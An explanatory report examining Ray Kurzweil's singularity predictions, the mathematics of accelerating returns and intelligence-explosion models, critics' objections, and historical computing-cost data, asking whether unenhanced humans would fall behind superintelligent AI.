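# Kurzweil's singularity and whether unenhanced humans would be left behind by superintelligent AI

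## What Kurzweil means by the singularity and who might be left behind

The technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which machines more intelligent than people drive change faster than people can follow. Its best-known advocate is the American inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), he predicts that AI will reach human level by 2029, and that by 2045 people will have connected their brains to it and multiplied their intelligence millions of times. He presents this as mostly good news, but if machines surpass human intelligence and keep improving, people who do not enhance their brains could lose their livelihoods, their say in how the world runs, or their lives.

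### Where the word comes from

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function has no defined value, as with 1/x when x is zero. Physicists use the word for the centre of a black hole, where the known laws break down. The Hungarian-American mathematician John von Neumann is the first person known to have applied it to technology. The evidence is a single sentence in an obituary, and it does not mention thinking machines. Ulam (1958), in *John von Neumann*, recalled a conversation about accelerating technology, which seemed to be heading for "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life could not go on in its familiar form.

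Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, tied the singularity to machine intelligence. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) argued that technology would soon produce "entities with greater than human intelligence", which would speed up all progress, including the creation of still more intelligent entities. The mathematician I. J. Good had named this feedback loop an intelligence explosion in 1965. Vinge thought von Neumann had only had normal progress in mind, but he considered superhuman intelligence essential to the singularity. Without it, he thought, the world would just get a glut of technical riches. He said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

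AI was only one of Vinge's four routes to superhuman intelligence. Large computer networks might "wake up" together with their users, links between people and computers might become so close that the user counted as superhuman, or biologists might improve the human brain. So the idea that people themselves might become superhuman was there from early on.

Kurzweil gradually made that possibility the centre of the story. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), he defined the singularity as change so fast and deep that it is "a rupture in the fabric of human history". The title is his name for the claim that each advance in technology speeds up the next, so that progress grows at least exponentially. He added that growth rates stay finite, and that the rupture exists only from the viewpoint of minds as limited as ours. In a set of questions and answers about his 2005 bestseller, *The Singularity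 Is Near*, he wrote that the singularity arrives when progress is so fast that "unenhanced human intelligence will be unable to follow it". By 2024, he was using the term for the merger of humans with AI, in which people expand their brains with "virtual neurons in the cloud".

This report combines Kurzweil's older description of the singularity, which concerns the speed of technological change, with his newer one, which concerns how people keep up with it. The term here means a period around 2045 when technological change becomes so fast that people can follow it only by merging with AI.

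### The timetable

Kurzweil's date for human-level AI goes back to his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, where he predicted that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. In that test, judges exchange text messages with a machine and with people, and the machine passes if the judges cannot tell which is which. Human-level AI usually means something broader, AI that can do the intellectual work people can do, but Kurzweil treats the two as arriving together. In a radio interview, Science Friday's *‘The Singularity Is Nearer,’ Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil* (2024), he mentioned the Turing test together with a computer that "can do anything a human can do". He also argues that a machine able to pass would have to pretend to be less capable than it is, since solving any maths problem instantly would show that it was not human. On his account, AI will already be well beyond the best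 humans in most fields by the time it counts as human-level.

The next step is superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task. The jacket of the 2024 book dates this to the 2030s. In the same decade, Kurzweil expects a brain-computer interface to connect the upper layers of the neocortex, the outer part of the brain, which handles abstract thought, to computers in the cloud. A brain-computer interface is a device that reads signals from the brain, writes signals to it, or both. For the hardware, Kurzweil (2006), in *Reinventing humanity*, imagined billions of microscopic robots called nanobots travelling through the bloodstream into the brain, where they would communicate with neurons and with one another.

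Connecting a brain to the cloud would make it more intelligent by freeing it from two biological limits. The skull limits how large a brain can grow, and neurons are slow. Kurzweil puts them at several hundred cycles per second, against several billion for digital hardware. The artificial part of the brain can then grow along with price-performance, the amount of computation a fixed sum of money buys, which Kurzweil says doubles about every sixteen months. He expects the artificial part to have thousands of times the capacity of the biological part when the link first works, and millions of times by 2045. These figures are consistent, since going from thousands to millions takes about ten doublings, or a little over thirteen years, which is roughly the time from the early 2030s to 2045.

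Kurzweil's curves measure computation, though, and he moves from a millionfold gain in computing power to a millionfold gain in intelligence without much argument. Vinge gave a good example of why one does not automatically follow from the other. A dog's mind running at enormous speed might live through a thousand years of dog life without reaching a single human insight. Kurzweil can reply that the link adds not only speed but also new layers to the neocortex, which allow more abstract thought. This may be right, but it is a hypothesis about brains, and a curve of computing costs can't establish it.

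The size of the gain Kurzweil predicts has also changed. In the answers on the 2005 book, he said that the nonbiological intelligence created in 2045 would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence at the time of writing. In a later statement, reported in Futurism's *Ray Kurzweil claims singularity will happen by 2045*, he said people would multiply their own effective intelligence a billionfold. In 2024 the figure was in the millions. His date for the singularity stayed at 2045 throughout, even in the 2024 interview with Science Friday, where he conceded that human-level AI would probably come before 2029. He still stood by his forecasts in September 2026, according to itmania.hu's Hungarian news report *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint*.

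It is hard to see a good reason for Kurzweil's choice of 2045 as the date of the singularity. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a commentary on his 2005 book, finds it unclear why a disruptive event should wait for hardware a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence, and why the developments he expects in the early 2030s would not already be profoundly disruptive. For someone worried about falling behind, the years just after machines surpass people seem more important than 2045.

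### Passing people and merging with them

People use the word "singularity" for two different ideas and often confuse them. In the first, machines permanently surpass humans. In the second, which is Kurzweil's, humans merge with machines, joining their minds to AI so closely that the two think as one system. No separate group of humans is then left for the machines to surpass. The worry about people being left behind comes from the first idea.

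Most of the people who announced in 2026 that the singularity had begun were not talking about merging with computers. *Welcome to the singularity* (Kahn, 2026) collects the announcements by Elon Musk in January, Sam Altman of OpenAI in July, the founders of the payments company Stripe in August, and Jack Clark, a cofounder of Anthropic, in October. Clark's announcement, *In which I tell the IMF the Singularity has begun* (Clark, 2026), is the most explicit. He quotes Vinge's definition and takes its main implication to be that science as a whole will speed up. As evidence he points to AI systems that contribute core insights in mathematics, help to design drugs and operate laboratory equipment. All of that could be true without anyone having connected their brain to a computer. Musk and Altman have also said that people will eventually have to merge with computers, and Kahn reports that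 they see this as the only hope of controlling superintelligent machines. They treat merger as a remedy for being surpassed by AI, which is a much less cheerful view than Kurzweil's.

Kurzweil's current schedule leaves a gap between the arrival of human-level AI and the technology for merging with it. In 2006, Kurzweil expected the key breakthroughs in nanotechnology around 2025, a few years before human-level AI, so the tools for merging would have been nearly ready when human-level AI arrived. In the 2024 book, Kurzweil expects the AI to come first and superhuman AI to help engineer the interfaces. Machines would then be ahead for some years while everyone was still unenhanced, including people who wanted to merge. The gap would be longer if human-level AI came early and the interfaces did not.

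Kurzweil also uses "merge" in a looser way, and this is easy to miss. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that civilisation would remain human even when most of its intelligence was nonbiological. Five years later he argued that machine intelligence "should still be considered human" because it derives from a civilisation of humans and machines. Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026) has him making much the same point about machines that use language: "It did not come from Mars. We created that." True enough, but this is a claim about where AI comes from. A translator who has lost her clients to a machine is no better off because humans built it. To reassure any particular person, Kurzweil needs the literal version, with a working link into that person's brain. (He has a stake in such links. Fortune lists him as an adviser to Subsense, a company that works on brain-computer interfaces.)

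### Who could fall behind

Enhancement means a lasting change to a person's brain or genes, or a direct link from brain to machine, that raises mental ability above the normal human range. An unenhanced human has an ordinary biological brain but may still use AI as an outside tool, even an excellent assistant on a phone. Uploading is a more drastic proposal to copy or move a mind from a brain to a computer, where it would run without a biological brain.

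Everyone falls behind if merger is impossible or comes too late to matter. Vinge hoped for merger but thought it would be difficult. He thought a slow link of 100 bits per second might be feasible and would greatly help stroke patients. Tapping the optic nerve might carry about a million bits per second, but it would require very precise electrodes and detailed knowledge of how vision is wired. He expected that adding a fast channel to the brain's existing ones would be much harder still. He suggested placing the electrodes while the brain was still forming in the embryo, starting with animals. If no other method worked, merger would be possible only for people not yet born.

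Others could merge with machines but refuse to. In 2001 Kurzweil noted with some amusement that such people wanted to stay unenhanced and also keep their place at the top of "the intellectual food chain". He expected superhuman machines to look after them as servants. More recently, on Science Friday, he said that few will hold out, since people once thought they would never carry a phone and now everybody does. The comparison is weaker than it sounds, because a phone stays outside the skull and its owner can put it away. And if people take up implants because they cannot earn a living without them, the refusers' worry will have come true even though hardly any refusers are left.

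Other people would gladly merge with machines but cannot, because they lack the money, they are ill, or their government forbids it. They face at least as much danger from enhanced people as from machines. One of Vinge's informal reviewers remarked that amplifying the intelligence of individuals "creates a rather sinister elite", and Vinge took the point seriously. He wrote that evolution has taught humans to treat competition as deadly, and that a mind built from scratch might be kinder than an amplified human one.

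The phone is a better analogy. Kurzweil notes that smartphones went from almost nowhere to connecting most of the world's population within about two decades, and cheap interfaces might spread in the same way. If artificial capacity doubles every sixteen months, the pioneers will have eight times the capacity they started with by the time someone connects four years after them. A latecomer who can buy the current version, as phone buyers do, would catch up on the first day. The gap would last only if the pioneers had used their head start to acquire something that does not become easier to get, such as land or political power.

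### The worry in four steps

Stated as an argument, the worry runs like this:

1. AI passes human ability for good.
2. Unenhanced people cannot catch up.
3. Those who fall behind lose income, influence or safety.
4. That loss is an existential catastrophe.

An existential catastrophe is human extinction or the permanent loss of most of what humanity could have become, so people could survive one. One example is disempowerment, in which people lose real influence over the economy, the state and the future, whether or not they survive. Kurzweil also uses the term "existential catastrophe", but the examples in his introduction are a devastating pandemic and a chain reaction of self-replicating machines. Either could kill enhanced and unenhanced people alike, so these examples are reasons to fear powerful technology but have little to do with falling behind.

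Each step depends on the ones before it, so doubts add up quickly. Someone who gave every step an 80 per cent chance, assuming the earlier steps held, would give the whole argument a chance of about 41 per cent.

The steps also require very different evidence. Evidence on the first includes theories of accelerating progress and self-improving machines, long records of computing costs and economic growth, and forecasts and tests of AI. Some of the test results are already startling. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical papers by an unreleased model, which Kahn says addressed more than 370 outstanding problems. But these results are only in mathematics, and the first step would have to hold permanently in nearly every field.

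Whether unenhanced people can catch up depends partly on brain emulation, genetics and trials of brain implants, because these determine whether anyone has to stay unenhanced. It also depends on how much an unenhanced person can do with a strong machine as a tool. Vinge wanted chess tournaments to admit teams of humans and computers, to see whether a team could beat a computer alone. Researchers have since run similar experiments on many kinds of work. The important question is whether the human still adds anything once the machine is better than the human at the task.

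Economic models and labour data bear on the third step, at least for income. This step needs a mechanism, such as falling wages or the loss of political bargaining power, because being less able than someone else does not by itself make a person poor or unsafe. Children with competent parents, for example, can be safe and well provided for. Influence is harder to measure than income, and there is less evidence on it.

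No experiment can settle the fourth step, because it depends on what would count as losing most of humanity's future. Would a long, comfortable life under the care of machines count? Would a world in which everyone had merged with machines count, if merging had replaced them with different people? Philosophers have worked on both questions, mostly by argument and thought experiment. Surveys can only estimate how many people would refuse enhancement and how many would rather slow AI down. Slowing AI down would delay the first step instead of preparing for the second.

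## Theories of accelerating progress and self-improving machines

Two theories support the first step of the worry, that AI will permanently surpass human ability. Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns covers technology in general, whether or not any machine can think. The theory of an intelligence explosion concerns only machines that design better machines. The two theories use different equations and can be wrong for different reasons, though people often confuse them.

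### Kurzweil's equations

Kurzweil set out a small mathematical model in his 2001 essay. V is the price-performance of computers. W is the world's knowledge of how to design and build them. Kurzweil assumes that V is proportional to W, and that W accumulates in proportion to V, since engineers with better computers learn faster. Together these assumptions give

dW/dt = a·W

where a is a constant. Knowledge then grows like money at compound interest, W = W₀·e^(at), where W₀ is the stock of knowledge at the start. V grows exponentially too, much as in Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip.

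Kurzweil needed more than that, because his figures for actual machines showed the doubling time itself shrinking over the twentieth century. So he let spending on computation, N, grow exponentially as well. Knowledge now accumulates in proportion to the total amount of computation, N times V, and the equation becomes

dW/dt = a·e^(bt)·W

where b is the growth rate of spending. Dividing both sides by W and integrating from 0 to t gives

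ln(W/W₀) = (a/b)·(e^(bt) − 1)

and so

W = W₀·exp[(a/b)·(e^(bt) − 1)].

This is a double exponential, an exponential whose exponent also grows exponentially.

The essay gives a different solution, V = Ca·(Cb^(Cc·t))^(Cd·t), where Ca to Cd are constants. Raising a power to a power multiplies the exponents, so this expression equals Ca·Cb^(Cc·Cd·t²), and its exponent grows only as t squared. It is therefore not a double exponential, although it looks like one because one power sits on top of another. If spending doubles every decade, the percentage growth rate in year 100 is 512 times the rate in year 10 under the correct solution, but only ten times under Kurzweil's printed solution.

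The slip understates Kurzweil's case but does little harm, since the curve he fits to the century's computing data has the correct double-exponential form. His treatment of N, the spending on computing, is a more serious problem. He says that people put more resources into a technology as it becomes more effective, but in his equation spending rises on a fixed schedule, whatever happens to computers. All the acceleration beyond an ordinary exponential comes from that schedule, which can't continue indefinitely because spending on computers can't outgrow the economy. Once N levels off, the model returns to ordinary exponential growth.

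Kurzweil's best-known figure comes from a simpler rule. He says the overall rate of progress doubles every decade, so that the twenty-first century will hold about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of 2001. Under this rule the rate after t years is 2^(t/10) times the starting rate, and the total for the century is the area under that curve:

(10/ln 2)·(2^10 − 1) ≈ 14,800 years.

Kurzweil's larger number matches the result of counting each decade at its final rate, which gives 10·(2 + 4 + … + 1,024) = 20,460. The same shortcut reproduces his claim that the next hundred years' worth of progress would take only 25 calendar years, whereas continuous doubling gives 30. Kurzweil also says that the doubling is itself speeding up, which would raise the total again, so the discrepancy doesn't refute his argument. The lack of a unit of progress is a bigger problem, because a year of progress at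 today's rate is clear for transistor counts but hard to define for medicine or law.

### S-curves, and why there is no mathematical singularity

Exponential growth in nature usually stops. Rabbits that reach a new habitat multiply until food and space run out, and their numbers follow an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, then quickly, then levelling off. In *An overview of models of technological singularity*, Sandberg (2009) writes the curve as dX/dt = g·X·(K − X), where X is the quantity that grows, g sets the speed and K is the ceiling. Growth is almost exponential while X is small and slows as X approaches K.

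Kurzweil accepts that every technology follows such a curve, but he claims that a new technology takes over each time. In *celebrating* (2020), a collection of his essays for the fifteenth anniversary of his 2005 book, he gives the example of vacuum tubes. Engineers kept shrinking them until they couldn't make them any smaller and still hold the vacuum, and then transistors took over. He counts five paradigms in computing (electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits) and expects three-dimensional circuits to be the sixth.

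A series of S-curves can add up to exponential growth, but only if each successor arrives on time and is good enough. If each paradigm improves price-performance a thousandfold over twenty years and then stalls just as the next one starts, five paradigms improve it by a factor of 10^15 in a century, with an average doubling time of about two years. If each paradigm instead takes ten years longer than the last to deliver its thousandfold gain, growth is no longer exponential, even though every shift still happens.

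Kurzweil's equations include neither ceilings nor successors, so they can't show which of these cases is real. He expects successors because each stage leaves better tools for the next and markets keep rewarding ingenuity. Both reasons are plausible, but neither shows when a successor will arrive. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) recalls a warning from demography. In 1960, after world population growth had long been accelerating, a famous model projected that the population would become infinite by 2026.

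Physics limits exponential growth. Sandberg notes that even a civilisation spreading through space at the speed of light gains territory only as the cube of time, which any exponential eventually outruns. He also gives a bound of about 10^43 bits on the information that a one-kilogram system a metre in size can hold. A ten-terabyte drive that doubled its capacity every year would reach that bound in just under a century. Kurzweil thinks such limits will start to matter within a couple of centuries, but not this century.

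None of his curves reaches infinity at any date. Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, contrasts 2^t, which is always finite, with 1/(1 − t), which has a true mathematical singularity at t = 1. Surprisingly little separates the two kinds of growth. The roboticist Hans Moravec was himself surprised by this, and Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, shows that any exponent above 1 is enough:

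| Growth rule | Resulting curve | Infinite at a finite date? |
|---|---|---|
| dx/dt = k | straight line | no |
| dx/dt = k·x | exponential | no |
| dx/dt = k·x·log x | double exponential | no |
| dx/dt = k·x^1.1 | hyperbolic | yes |

If computing power starts out doubling every year, it would reach infinity in about 14 years with an exponent of 1.1, and in about 144 years with an exponent of 1.01.

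Kurzweil's verbal account comes close to crossing this line. If spending did respond even weakly to computing power, with N proportional to V^0.1, his equation would have an exponent of 1.1 and V would reach infinity in a finite time. He also calls it conservative to make V only proportional to knowledge, since independent innovations multiply one another's effects. Moravec's *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999) had already assumed that computing power grows exponentially with knowledge and that computers do all the research. This gave V = −1/t, which is infinite at t = 0.

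Kurzweil rejects that result. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) reports that in a 2003 exchange with Vinge and Moravec, Kurzweil argued that the x·log x rule was more plausible because he could not see how to get infinite knowledge "from a finite world". This is sensible, but it means he chose the equation partly for its conclusion. Sandberg points out that growth economists often do the same by picking equations for knowledge that rule out explosions. He thinks a model with a singularity can still fit well until something outside the model intervenes.

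Kurzweil's model also does not specify who or what makes the discoveries. W could grow in the same way if unenhanced engineers, using ever better tools, made every discovery themselves, so the model alone does not show that machines will leave people behind.

### Machines that design machines

In 1965, I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good wrote that there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and that human intelligence would fall far behind.

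That "unquestionably" hides several assumptions. The philosopher David Chalmers separated them so that sceptics would have to say which one they reject. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, has three premises:

1. There will be AI, meaning a machine at least as intelligent as an average human.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+, a machine more intelligent than the most intelligent human.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++, a machine at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

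AI++ is superintelligence. Chalmers allows centuries for the first premise and decades for each of the others. He qualifies all three with "absent defeaters", where a defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to build others, such as a war, a lack of interest or a deliberate ban.

For the first premise, Chalmers argues that the brain is a machine that people will eventually be able to emulate, and that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers should be able to do it faster. The second premise requires people to build the first human-level AI by what he calls an extendible method, one they can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction creates human-level intelligence but is not extendible, because parents cannot easily improve the process to have more intelligent children. Brain emulation may not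 be extendible either, since a more accurate copy of a brain is no more intelligent than the original. Machine learning probably is extendible, because engineers can improve the algorithm or train for longer.

The argument depends mostly on the third premise. Chalmers supports it with a proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every generation is 10 per cent more intelligent than its designer, the 49th is more than a hundred times as intelligent as the original. But if the gains halve each time, from 10 per cent to 5 per cent to 2.5 per cent and so on, intelligence never rises more than about 21 per cent above the starting point. Machines design better machines in both cases, and Good's argument alone does not establish which to expect.

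Chalmers offers little evidence for the proportionality thesis. He remarks that Alan Turing was only somewhat better at design than an average person, yet Turing designed a computer while the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is one observation from the very start of computing, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made. He adds that some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing computers, and that Turing's computers could not design anything. These objections seem right, and they leave the thesis without support, though they don't refute it.

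In *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), Chalmers reports that an audience member in Berkeley parodied the argument for an intelligence explosion by asking about a "superteacher", who surpasses all existing teachers at teaching. Teaching teachers is a kind of teaching, so superteachers would train still better ones, and there would be a teaching explosion. Nobody expects this, presumably because pupils' brains limit what any teacher can do. The comparison may fail for software, which isn't limited by a brain of fixed size, but that would be because of how software differs from brains and not because of the argument's form. Chalmers says the prospects for a full singularity may depend largely on the proportionality thesis, which holds that increases in intelligence bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. He was mildly disappointed that none of his 26 commentators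 concentrated on it.

He also shows that the argument does not require intelligence to be a single quantity. It needs only one ability that amplifies itself, such as programming, and other abilities that improve with it. This makes the argument more robust but its conclusion less certain to matter, because an explosion in programming might advance science without improving political judgement or wisdom. Whether people would lose their income or influence, as some fear, depends on which abilities improve along with programming.

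Enhanced brains could start an intelligence explosion too, but Chalmers suspects that enhancement with a biological core would be a first stage at best. Neurons are slow and the brain's architecture may limit thought, so wholly artificial systems would pull ahead at some point. This is awkward for Kurzweil, though less so because he expects the artificial part of an enhanced mind to dwarf the biological part. That expectation also makes the biological part seem less and less important.

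### When each doubling comes faster than the last

Recent work replaces the proportionality thesis with a number that researchers can try to estimate. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), for example, Eth and Davidson imagine AI that runs on a fixed stock of computers and can do all the research needed to improve AI software. Better software lets the same computers run more AI researchers, which speeds up research, but the easy improvements run out, which slows it down.

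Their toy model shows how progress can either speed up or fizzle out. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double the software's efficiency, so the same computers can then run two researchers. If the next two doublings take six and 18 papers, the three doublings last 2 months, 3 months and 4.5 months, and progress fizzles out. If they take only 3 and 4.5 papers, the doublings last 2 months, 1.5 months and a little over 1 month, and infinitely many fit into eight months if the pattern continues. Research gets harder in both cases, but because the workforce doubles each time, progress speeds up as long as the work needed for each doubling grows by less than a factor of two.

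The returns parameter r is the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. Each doubling of software needs 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before, but twice as many researchers share it, so it takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long. With r = 0.7, each doubling takes about 35 per cent longer than the last. With r = 1, they all take the same time, and growth is exponential. With r = 3, each takes 63 per cent as long as the last, and if the first takes a month, software in the model becomes infinitely good in under three months. Kurzweil's simple model, in which knowledge grows in step with total computation, has r = 1. It gives exponential growth because it assumes, in effect, that ideas get harder to find at exactly the rate at which computers get better at finding them.

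Forethought's paper estimates r from records of how quickly human researchers improved various kinds of software. Its central estimate for computer vision is 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. The other estimates are 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, and 3.5 for programs that solve logical satisfiability problems. Most of these are above 1, but they vary widely, and the vision figure measures training efficiency, while the toy model concerns the efficiency of running a system.

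In a follow-up, Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), r starts between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2, and falls to zero as software approaches its physical and practical limits. Its forecast is more moderate than Good's, with about a 60 per cent chance that AI makes more than three years of progress in one year and about a 20 per cent chance that it makes more than ten. The paper acknowledges that its estimate of the distance to these limits, 6 to 16 orders of magnitude, is largely guesswork.

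Using a single r still treats all research effort as interchangeable. The economist Karthik Tadepalli points out the odd implication that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, therefore divides the feedback into efficiency and capability. Efficiency is the amount of research that AI produces per unit of computation on tasks it can already do, and capability is the share of research tasks it can do at all. Efficiency gains alone leave research held up by the tasks that people must still do, while capability gains alone spread a fixed number of computers over more and more tasks.

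Capability and efficiency each have their own return, and both returns must exceed 1 for an explosion. Tadepalli estimates the capability return at 3.45, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.60 to 8.22, and the efficiency return at 1.07, with an interval from 0.45 to 2.52. An explosion occurs in 49 per cent of his simulations. This figure does not account for the computation needed to train new models or to run experiments, either of which could slow progress. In his model, AI never automates research completely, but an explosion can still happen if the share of the work done by people shrinks fast enough.

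Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, raises a different problem with these models. In smooth equations, improvements feed back instantly, but designing and training each new system takes time, which Ord calls the generation time. He proves that growth can reach infinity at a finite date only if generation times shrink towards zero so quickly that infinitely many generations fit into a finite period. If generations have any minimum length, no singularity occurs, however large the improvements are.

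This is a good reason to doubt that the graph would ever become vertical, but progress could still be very fast. In one of Ord's examples, each generation adds the square of its current level. Starting from 1, the levels run 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. If every generation took six months, the level would rise about three-millionfold in two and a half years without a singularity.

### The case against runaway growth

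Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, thinks the argument confuses being good at a task with being good at getting better at it. People learn particular skills far more easily than they learn how to learn. Deep learning had made great advances in recognising speech and images, he wrote in 2016, but none of this had improved deep learning itself. That description of AI is now out of date. AI systems have since found better algorithms for multiplying matrices, written code for their successors and run experiments to improve other models. Ord lists all of these as early cases of the loop, and AI companies report that this work has sped up their research. Walsh's distinction still holds, but AI has proved able to acquire skill at improving AI.

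He also objects that human intelligence is nothing special, so there is no reason to expect an explosion when AI passes it. But the r models depend only on AI being able to do AI research, which could happen before or after AI matches people at everything else. He also uses Vinge's example of a dog whose mind gains nothing from running faster. Chalmers reasonably replies that a being that could do in one second what hundreds of geniuses did in five years on the Manhattan Project would be far beyond any person, even if its individual thoughts were no better than theirs.

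Walsh and Thorstad both object that self-improvement faces diminishing returns. Walsh imagines a system in which every improvement is half the size of the last, so that it can improve forever and never get past a fixed level. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond where the easy fish are caught first, and argues that better anglers can't change this because it is a property of the pond. Eth, Davidson and Tadepalli agree that returns diminish and include the effect in their equations, but they dispute its size. Even when progress fizzles in their equations, with r below 1, software keeps improving more and more slowly without limit, whereas Walsh's system never passes a fixed level. Thorstad's argument that a small rate of diminishing returns adds up over many cycles is stronger, because an r of 1.2 measured over a few doublings is weak evidence about r at the thirtieth.

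Thorstad's argument about bottlenecks is that if nine-tenths of a process speeds up enormously and the rest does not, the whole becomes at most ten times faster. Automating 99 per cent would raise that limit to a hundred, and 99.9 per cent to a thousand, so a bottleneck does not stop growth if it keeps shrinking. Tadepalli's capability return measures how quickly the bottleneck shrinks for work that people do, but not for building chip factories and power stations. Eth and Davidson avoid those bottlenecks by holding hardware fixed, so the intelligence explosion they describe has to come entirely from software.

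Thorstad's most interesting objection directly challenges Kurzweil's inference from growth in computing power to growth in intelligence. Transistor counts on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, a factor of about 33 million, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He notes that in chess, Go, weather prediction and protein folding, exponential increases in computation brought only linear gains in performance.

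It is weaker as an argument against an intelligence explosion, because so much depends on how one measures intelligence. Chess and Go players use Elo ratings, on which a 400-point lead means odds of about ten to one at any level of play. A linear rise in Elo is therefore an exponential rise in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Walsh himself notes that exponential growth becomes linear on a logarithmic scale. "Linear" and "millionfold" mean little without units, and the odds of beating a fixed human opponent are probably the better unit for judging whether people would be left behind.

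Both critics also point out that physical laws constrain any machine, and Walsh adds that some problems are too hard for even exponential improvement to solve. But people face the same limits, and whether they fall behind depends on their ability relative to machines. If neither humans nor machines can solve an undecidable problem, that problem gives humans no advantage. Walsh grants that there is no reason to think human intelligence is close to the maximum, though he sees little reason to think the maximum is far above it.

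Finally, Thorstad argues that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, and that no one has provided it. This is persuasive against the claim he attacks. In one model he cites, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in just under 18 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. His argument is less persuasive against Forethought's follow-up, which predicts a few years of progress in one year and then a slowdown. That claim is only moderately surprising, so moderately good evidence might be enough.

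### What has to come from measurement

The value of r has to be estimated from data. Tadepalli calculates that knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, compared with 24 per cent for all the other inputs together. An explosion occurs in none of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress, and in 85 per cent of those in the fastest fifth. Existing estimates of the rate of efficiency progress differ by a factor of ten. Every estimate of r so far comes from research that people did or directed, so applying it to research by machines would be an extrapolation even with better data.

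The height of the ceiling and the range of abilities that would rise together are also empirical questions. Theory does show that machines can surpass people without any acceleration, a point that tends to get lost in arguments about intelligence explosions. Sandberg describes a "linear takeover", in which human intelligence stays constant while machine intelligence rises in a straight line, overtakes it and stays ahead. Despite his objections to runaway growth, Walsh expected superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years of 2016.

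Acceleration mostly affects how much time people have to respond, and they might not have much even if self-improvement slows down. Suppose AI could do all AI research and the software took a month to double the first time. With r = 0.7, each doubling would take longer than the last, but the software would improve about thirtyfold in under a year. Kurzweil expects the first working link to the brain several years after human-level AI.

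## Historical data on computing costs, invention and growth

Kurzweil's theory predicts that computing should get cheaper at an ever faster rate. He also expects cheap computing to speed up everything else, so research and economic growth should be accelerating too. Long data series support his prediction about computing well for the twentieth century and less well since 2001. They show almost no sign of the acceleration he expects in the rest of the economy, at least before the current AI boom.

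### The chart of 49 machines

In the 2001 essay, Kurzweil plotted 49 famous calculators and computers, from the machines of the 1890 US census to the personal computers of his own day. For each one he worked out how many calculations per second $1,000 would buy, in constant dollars. Steady exponential growth makes a straight line on a logarithmic scale, but his points curved upwards. The doubling time was three years between 1910 and 1950, two years between 1950 and 1966, and about one year by 2001. He fitted this formula to the points:

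calculations per second per $1,000 = 10^(6·3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

In 1900 the exponent is 6 − 11 = −5, so $1,000 bought about one calculation every 28 hours. The 6 grows by a factor of 3.4 per century, so the doubling time shrinks steadily.

| Year | Calculations per second per $1,000 | Doubling time in the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 10^−5 | 4.1 years |
| 1950 | 1 | 2.2 years |
| 2001 | 4.5×10^9 | 1.2 years |
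| 2023 | 1.1×10^16 | 11 months |
| 2026 | 1.1×10^17 | 10.5 months |
| 2045 | 2.4×10^24 | 8 months |

The formula closely matches the older doubling times because Kurzweil chose its constants to fit them, so the real test is how well it matches those after 2000.

In a new chart in Kurzweil's 2024 book, covering 1939 to 2023, the curve has become what he describes as a "roughly straight line" on a logarithmic scale. A straight line means ordinary exponential growth, without the extra acceleration that his second equation was meant to explain. He adds that a dollar buys about 11,200 times as much computing as in 2005. That is fast growth, doubling every 16 months, but the formula predicts a gain of about 220,000 times between 2005 and 2023. *Halfway to the Singularity* (2025), an essay for the twentieth anniversary of the 2005 book, points out that on Kurzweil's own data $1,000 bought a hundred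 times less computing in 2023 than the 10^16 he had predicted.

Some people read the same record more favourably. The blog post *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* extends Kurzweil's plot to 2023 and finds the trend "essentially unabated". Both readings are understandable because the chart covers more than twenty orders of magnitude, which makes a shortfall of two hard to see. That shortfall still matters a lot to anyone who uses the curve to predict when the singularity will happen.

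Kurzweil's own defence is the trend's regularity. In recent remarks collected in *Ray Kurzweil*, he says growth since 1939 continued through wars and economic shocks, and that nobody could tell from the chart where one type of hardware ends and the next begins. This is good evidence that, so far, each new technology has arrived soon enough to continue the trend.

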